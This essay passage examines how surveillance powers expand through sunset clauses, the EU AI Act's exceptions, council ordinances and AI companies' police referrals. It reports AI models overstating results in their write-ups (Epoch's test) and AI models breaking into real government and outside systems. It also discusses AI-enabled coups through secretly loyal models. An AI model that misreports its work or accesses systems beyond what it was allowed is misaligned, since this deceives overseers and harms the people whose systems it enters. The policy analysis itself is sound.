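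2. The law for the 2030 Winter Olympics revived it until the same date, 31 December 2027, more than two years before those Games. Lahmar, in *Prolonger l'expérimentation de la VSA est inefficace et liberticide !*, a deputy who opposed this, pointed to the mixed evaluation.
3. A public order law known as RIPOST extended it to 2030. In June 2026 K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026), in *Amendement n° CL513*, had persuaded a committee of the lower house to delete the extension, but an amendment on the website of the Assemblée nationale sought to restore it, and the final law contains it. Parliament adopted that law in the night of 21 July, according to LCP's *Protoxyde d'azote, rodéos urbains, free parties* (2026). The Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026) reported.

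The experiment was meant to last 22 months, but its end date is now almost six years later than the first one. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the last law also lets police use the software beyond events, around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to the same risks. Each authorisation can last three months, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat persists. A ministerial order will list the places.

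Two other proposals would go further, though neither has become law. In February 2026 the lower house passed a bill that would let shops try such software against theft (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'utilisation par les commerçants d'outils d'analyse*, 2026). In May a senator introduced a bill to extend algorithmic video analysis to general use. That bill is waiting in committee (Assemblée nationale, *Étapes de lecture*, 2026).

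A good argument for the extension is that if the Olympics were a poor test because police stood everywhere, lawmakers should try the software in quieter places for longer. But then they would need to order the staged tests that the committee had wanted, and La Quadrature du Net reports that it is unclear whether the committee will continue. Meanwhile, the software becomes familiar. The Comité d'évaluation quotes a 2019 warning from the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, that experiments must not serve to accustom people to intrusive surveillance. In Suchman's terms, this familiarity would give the software cognitive legitimacy before anyone had shown that it worked.

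### How often a sunset clause ends a power

France's record is fairly typical of sunset clauses. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two, including Section 215, lapsed in 2020 after several renewals. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, a week after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The powers were to last six months, but Parliament renewed or re-enacted them until a permanent law replaced them more than 25 years later.

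McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2012), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, concluded that such clauses had mostly failed to produce the serious review that was supposed to justify them. This research follows particular countries, so it gives no overall rate of repeal. It does suggest that the clauses often fail because the legislature that sets the date can also move it, and a member who votes to let a power lapse risks blame for the next attack.

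Some sunset clauses have worked. In 2007 Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewing two powers from 2001, one to arrest people preventively and one to make witnesses testify before a judge. Parliament brought both back in April 2013, nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing. In January 2011 a British government that had promised to restore civil liberties let the maximum detention of terrorism suspects without charge fall from 28 days to 14 by not renewing the longer limit. Expiry was the default in both countries, so opponents only had to prevent renewal.

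The case against sunset clauses when lives are at stake is that a useful power can lapse by accident. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 largely because of disputes about an appointment and an election bill. Congress had reduced the danger by letting existing court approvals stay in force after a lapse. That is a sensible remedy, but it also removes the pressure to decide whether to renew the power.

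### Europe's ban and its exceptions

Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition and other live biometric identification in public places, except for three purposes:

- Searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
- Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
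- Finding a suspect in one of 16 kinds of crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes terrorism, murder, rape, armed robbery and drug trafficking.

Even for these purposes, a country must first pass its own law allowing the practice. Police must look for specific people, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, police must stop and delete the results.

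These rules are much narrower than British practice. They would rule out watchlists of people who have overstayed a visa, and probably the checks on registered sex offenders at the Notting Hill Carnival. They would probably also have kept David Cheneler off the watchlist that led London officers to find him with a six-year-old girl, unless police already suspected him of a listed crime. His case is the strongest argument against the European rules. With a longer list of exceptions, police would catch more such men, but they would also observe many more people who are not wanted for anything.

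The rule also exempts national security and covers only identification without significant delay, so searches of recorded images come under looser rules. Hungary tested these limits within weeks. In March 2025 its parliament allowed police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to find people who attended, who faced fines of up to about €500. Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU rule prohibited this, partly because the answer depended on how fast police processed the pictures. A very large crowd marched in Budapest that June anyway. Police later said they would not pursue people who had merely taken part, and the size of the crowd probably protected them more than the AI Act did.

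### Councils that vote before police buy

In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union began campaigning for local ordinances requiring police to publish a policy for a surveillance tool and win a council vote before buying it or using it in a new way. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first that June, and more than 20 cities and counties have some version.

Outright refusals seem to be rare. In San Diego in 2023, the city's privacy board recommended against streetlight cameras with licence-plate readers, but the council approved them. The next year the council narrowed the ordinance itself, which police had found burdensome. There seems to be no count of refusals across all the cities, and one would be hard to interpret because a department that expects to lose may never ask, or may withdraw, as the sponsor of the New Orleans ordinance did before any vote. A low refusal rate could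 therefore mean that councils approve everything or that the weakest requests never reach them.

The evidence that police got around the rules is clearer. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches for them after the city banned the technology in 2019. None of the searches found a match. New Orleans detectives had also asked other agencies for searches before their city's ban, and they received private alerts after it. An ordinance controls what a city buys, but a neighbouring force, a federal agency or a charity with cameras can still give its police the results for free.

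Voters can also loosen the rule. In March 2024 San Franciscans, worried about crime, approved a measure that lets police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before the city's legislators consider a policy for it. The police chief could then cite a year of arrests made with the tool when legislators vote. This weakens the most important part of the ordinance, since councils find it easier to refuse a tool that nobody yet depends on.

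Most ordinances that require council approval let police use an unapproved tool in an emergency and report on it afterwards, which answers the usual objection that approval takes months and a kidnapping can't wait. A better objection is that councillors lack expertise. Before New Orleans councillors voted to allow facial recognition, they knew almost nothing about how often it had helped. That is a reason to run trials and publish the results, and a council that votes before police buy a tool can make such a trial a condition of the purchase.

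### What enforcement depends on

The table compares these limits with some from the earlier cases.

| Kind of limit | Who could enforce it | What happened when someone wanted more |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's promise (Singapore, 2020) | Nobody | Police could already demand the data |
| Website's opt-in rule (GEDmatch) | The site's owners | A judge's warrant overrode it within two months |
| Purpose limitation (British Columbia) | Commissioner and courts | ICBC stopped the searches |
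| Sunset clause (France) | The legislature that set it | Parliament extended and widened the power |
| Ban with exceptions (EU) | Judges and national regulators | Hungary legislated around it |
| Approval before purchase (American cities) | The council | Police obtained results from others |
| Deletion (Singapore, 2024) | Nobody needs to | Nothing is left to search |

An enforcer outside the user's control matters a great deal, but it may still allow wider use. On 23 July 2026 the French Constitutional Council upheld most of a criminal justice law but struck out the part that would have let investigators use recreational DNA tests to solve old crimes, according to LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026). Three weeks later the same court allowed the wider video experiment. Penalties for breaking the rules matter too. Singapore made misuse a crime, but when the FBI broke a Justice Department policy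 while investigating the Idaho murders, a judge still admitted the evidence.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because limits often held where the tool had little to offer. Vancouver's police saw no advantage in ICBC's software, Singapore deleted the data after its epidemic was over, and the American call records programme had produced almost nothing. These limits may have survived because few people wanted to cross them. The best evidence against this is Britain's DNA database, which police valued highly but still had to cut back after the European ruling.

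Limits are hardest to keep in emergencies. Police will probably break a rule that has no exception the first time a child is missing, and that breach then becomes a precedent. EU legislators did better by writing the exception in advance, giving police a day to seek approval from a reviewer outside the force, and requiring them to delete the results if the reviewer refuses. The review works only if the exception is narrow enough for the reviewer to refuse some requests. The British government's proposed test is so loose that its planned watchdog would seldom have grounds to object.

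## What the pattern suggests for powerful AI

ICBC had to buy software that accepted outside pictures before it could search its licence photographs for car thieves, and the Met had to mount cameras in Croydon. But anyone with access to a general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can put it to a new use just by typing a different request.

Suppose a police department pays for a model to summarise incident reports. An analyst could ask the same model which residents are most likely to cause trouble at next week's demonstration. This new use would require no tender or installation that a councillor or reporter might notice. Marx's point that each extra use of a system costs less than the first applies strongly here, since the extra use would cost almost nothing. The department would still need records about the residents, though, and rules on who may use those records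 don't depend on the tool.

One supplier's terms can also govern very many users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply to everyone who uses the company's tools, and a user who breaks them may lose access. In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (quoted in Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026), so a historian will get the same answer as a would-be attacker. No city ordinance could narrow a tool's use so widely or so fast. But the company can widen its terms just as fast, and a government that wants them wider needs to press only one firm, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Suppliers have much less control over models that people can download and run themselves.

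A single AI model can also prove theorems, write code and draft police reports, which makes it much easier to assume that success at one task carries over to the others. By contrast, few people would take a face match in Croydon as evidence that facial recognition software can forecast burglaries.

### From theorems to AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues carefully for an inference of this kind. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

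Mathematics was a major reason for the change. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours. The argument from there to AI research has four steps:

1. AI now solves well-defined problems with checkable answers, including some that defeated experts for decades.
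2. Much AI research consists of such problems, because a new training recipe either produces a better model or does not.
3. Progress in AI has needed little new theory. It has come from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, and models are very good at both.
4. AI will therefore soon do AI research as well as the best people do.

The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that this matters more in mathematics, where the aim is understanding, than in AI companies, which want whatever works. That is a good answer, but the comparison between proofs and training recipes is more doubtful. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply and with near certainty, while a training recipe costs money to test and may fail on a large model even if it works on a small one.

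*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested the conclusion more directly. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol saved 15 per cent as much computing as the human method, and the one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 saved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

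Unlike the theorems, Epoch's test comes from the right field, but it covers one problem and two models, and stronger models were on sale by November. Epoch also tried two newer models, which did better without fully solving the task. Those two already knew of the human method, so their scores cannot show whether they could have invented it. The comparison was also hard because Epoch chose a human idea that had succeeded. Most ideas for better training fail, and an ordinary researcher with the same budget might have scored poorly too. The standard is fair because Patel's forecast is about matching the best researchers, but a low score in October is weak evidence of what models will do in two years.

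Patel has better evidence than the theorems. The evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Other forecasters who know all this still disagree. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

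Patel does not extend the argument to every kind of work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered a reader who uses AI daily at work and objected that it did not perform like that. Patel agreed that models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity, and said it was "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can do all white-collar work. An official who buys a model because of headlines about mathematics may make that mistake.

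An AI's success at proofs is weak evidence that it will do well at tasks whose results nobody can check quickly. Predicting whether a particular person will commit murder is an extreme example because, as with crime forecasts, acting on the prediction removes the chance to check whether it was right.

### The report OpenAI did not make

AI companies already make judgements of that kind. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Staff reviewed the account and banned it for breaking the company's rules on violence, but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that their threshold required. *RCMP confirm police were contacted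 about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (Vancouver Sun, 2026) reported that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack. The company then discovered that the attacker had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

Supporters of monitoring had no success to cite after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but they did not need one. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that the attack "could have been prevented" and that AI companies could not be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. Companies that read private conversations are usually criticised for seeing too much, but ministers complained that OpenAI had reported too little. Innes's phrase "failure legitimates expansion" describes this closely.

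OpenAI may have loosened its criteria for police reports before the shooting. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* recorded that by autumn 2025 the company had confirmed that its staff might report threats against other people to the police, but would direct suicidal users to professional help. O'Leary also wrote that the company had loosened its criteria "several months ago", so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the looser criteria it would have reported the account. Global News asked when the change took place and got no answer. If the change came before the shooting, the shooting didn't cause it, but the shooting did make it very hard to criticise. The shooting also led OpenAI to promise that it would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and review the thresholds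 of its automated systems.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the procedure. Software scans what users write and how they behave. Trained staff read the flagged conversations in context and pass the most worrying to colleagues to investigate further. The company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others. A service for answering questions now also generates police reports about a few of its users. Koops would call that function creep only if nobody had openly decided on it. OpenAI did publish its rules, but no legislature had voted on them, and Canadian privacy law did not require companies to report anything.

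OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and said that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. It linked to two cases:

- In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer whom they accused of planning to kill his eight-year-old son, which Correio Braziliense (2026) reported was to avoid paying child support. OpenAI had sent the records to the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies guilt and says that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies.
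- In Florida, a man faced cyberstalking charges. This is probably the case in Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, in which the man described waiting for the woman outside her gym with flowers and shooting her if she rejected him. He had bought three guns. He pleaded guilty and avoided prison.

The Brazilian referral may have saved a child, but no court has tested the accusation. The Florida man had already repeatedly called and texted the woman and sent her photographs of his guns, so she could have gone to the police herself, though she presumably did not know about the plan. In a case that OpenAI did not cite, French police arrested a Strasbourg man in April after he asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent, according to an aggregator's summary, Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg*.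 They found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only put questions to an AI. He had a history of psychiatric problems and went from custody to involuntary hospital care. It is unclear how the FBI, which alerted the French, learned of the conversation.

A hypothetical calculation shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom are planning serious violence and discuss it there. The software flags 90 of them, and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the other users, or about 5,000 people. Reviewers then report 80 of the 90 plotters to the police, along with 2 per cent of the 5,000, so 100 of the 180 reports concern people with no plan. After a massacre the company loosens its criteria, and reviewers now report 85 plotters and 5 per cent of the others, or 250 people. The police therefore receive reports on five more plotters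 and 150 more people who were not planning anything. That may be worth it if officers make discreet checks and polite visits, but much less so if they send an armed unit.

Doctors and therapists already warn the police about some dangerous patients, and few people would want a company to keep quiet about a specific plan to kill a child. The danger lies in the incentives, because a company that misses an attacker faces pressure from ministers and lawsuits, but usually no penalty for a wrong report. By July, British Columbia was planning legal action against OpenAI (Strickland, 2026, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). Its attorney general has since asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to hold AI accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI*). Under Eby's proposal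 for one national threshold, the decision would at least be made openly. But if the law punishes companies only for failing to report, they will report more and more people to be safe, so it should also require them to publish how many reports came to nothing.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027, after the wider monitoring has begun. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user fixates on violence, and OpenAI may then pause the account. The company is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The same office stopped ICBC from searching licence photographs for the police.

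### If one person could kill millions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the logic of prevention much further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019):

1. Continued research may at some point produce a technology with which a few people can cheaply devastate civilisation.
2. Among billions of people, some would use it.
3. The threat of punishment will not deter all of them, and one success is enough.
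4. Unless the world can prevent the technology from spreading, states will therefore have to stop nearly every attempt in advance, which means watching nearly everyone.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident such a technology won't appear. The paper sketches a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene when it flags something. Bostrom also warns that building this system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intended to use it that way.

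Advanced AI might supply the dangerous knowledge, and it also makes watching everyone practical, because software can read what no police force has the staff to read. If all the argument's premises hold, its conclusion is hard to escape. But with AI, states may have an alternative to watching everyone. The most capable models come from a few companies, so governments can inspect those companies and restrict what the models will help with. This option gets weaker as freely downloadable models improve.

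A system like Bostrom's would also have to stay limited to preventing mass murder for decades, even during riots and manhunts. Within 20 months, Delhi's police went from using facial recognition to find lost children to using it to identify "habitual protesters". And no number of years without an attack could show that a system like Bostrom's was unnecessary, because it could always be defended as insurance, as Morell defended the phone records programme.

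### Who holds the power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, focuses more on the people who control AI than on lone attackers. Anyone seizing power has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do their work, a leader would need far fewer people. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one person, openly or in secret, and a handful of people might have sole access to the strongest systems. A small group could then take over a country, even a democracy, without broad support.

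The argument depends on a forecast that AI will be able to replace soldiers and officials. The other conditions are closer to being met. The analyst Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) in November that about a third of the computing capacity coming online this year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson and colleagues want models that refuse to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several independent institutions. But a government can use a crisis to demand a model without refusals. The supplier can decline to provide one, which is a safeguard against such a government but also leaves the supplier with a good deal of power.

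*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose power without anyone setting out to take it. States and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. Competition pushes each organisation to replace people with AI wherever that is cheaper. As these organisations need people less, they have less incentive to serve them, and people have less leverage to reverse the process. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, which makes this the closest of these arguments to function creep. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they do little paid work and states still look after them. But pensioners vote, and elections depend on people to run them and enforce the results. How much of this happens depends on whether voters use their influence while they still have it.

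Some of this can happen without stronger AI. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, among them Britain's facial recognition vans, American licence-plate readers, and China's predictive policing platform, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. They found features that help authoritarian rule in both democracies and autocracies, though in different mixtures, where they had expected marked differences. For instance, agencies turned administrative data over to law enforcement, and users neglected checks meant to keep humans in charge. The study can't show how common this is, because it covers only six systems, chosen partly because they were well documented, but it does show that elections alone don't prevent it.

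Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's effects to arrive more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They want institutional reform, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence. On this view, there is time to write rules before the dangerous uses arrive.

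The cases support part of this. Project Maven took about nine years to go from labelling video to a settled place in the defence budget, and many police forces barely used the software they had bought. But institutions are also slow to restrain use. Maryland passed a model law on genetic genealogy but did not fund it, and Britain's police had been using live facial recognition for 11 years before ministers proposed a law to govern it. Slow adoption doesn't help much if oversight is even slower. Crises can also speed up adoption without speeding up oversight, as happened with Britain's camera vans.

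### When the AI does the damage

In June 2026 OpenAI's models got into the systems of four Australian agencies. The government did not learn of the best-known breach, of a Medicare data portal, until September, and the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", *Information Age* reported in November. OpenAI apologised and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

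These failures led to tighter controls and more scrutiny, whereas a famous arrest helps a tool win acceptance. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, and it now trains them without a live connection, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

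The restraint was real but limited. OpenAI's pause was its own choice, lasted under two weeks, and covered training and testing but not the products already on sale. The investigations have not begun. People could react only once they knew what had happened, which in Australia took about three months.

Tumbler Ridge was also a failure, yet it led to more monitoring of users, because the obvious remedy when a tool fails to catch someone is to extend it. When a tool harms someone, as when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams or an AI agent broke into a government system, the obvious remedy is to restrict it. AI companies face both kinds of failure at once, so over the next few years they may watch both their models and their users more closely. This is a guess based on a handful of events in a single year.

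### Limits that suit a general-purpose model

A council vote before police buy a tool does little if the police already have a model and give it another task. Some ordinances also require a vote on new uses. Those would still apply, but they can't be enforced unless someone notices the new use. For that, agencies would have to log what staff ask the model to do and let an outsider read the logs.

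Sunset clauses have a different weakness, which is that the technology can change before they expire. France's video experiment was meant to last 22 months, and software that detects abandoned bags might not change much in that time. But suppliers now replace general-purpose models within months, so a legislature could approve one system, read an evaluation of a second and renew the authority for a third. An expiry date would work better if a major change of model also required a new test.

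Rules about data should carry over best, because they don't depend on what the tool can do. A court order to search passport photographs is just as necessary when a chatbot does the searching, and no model can search records that an agency has deleted. However, a model trained on personal data may retain some of it after the originals are deleted. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms for disaster response, Longo (2026) argues that designers should build in purpose limitation from the start. Otherwise operators' habits become procedures, the procedures shape what people think a crisis permits, and exceptional measures can become normal.

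Another approach is to divide a power so that nobody can use it alone. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system, due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, that ties each AI agent to a real person or organisation without revealing their identity to the businesses the agent deals with. The Ministry of Public Security knows the identities, the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym, and tracing someone means compelling both. He, Shan and colleagues, some of whom work for bodies that run the system, admit that nothing technical stops a state that compels both agencies, though the split does create a record in two places. Bostrom suggested a similar safeguard for the panopticon, which would need permission from several independent parties before it could operate. The protection depends on whether one of the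 parties is free to refuse, and in an emergency a government will press all of them at once.
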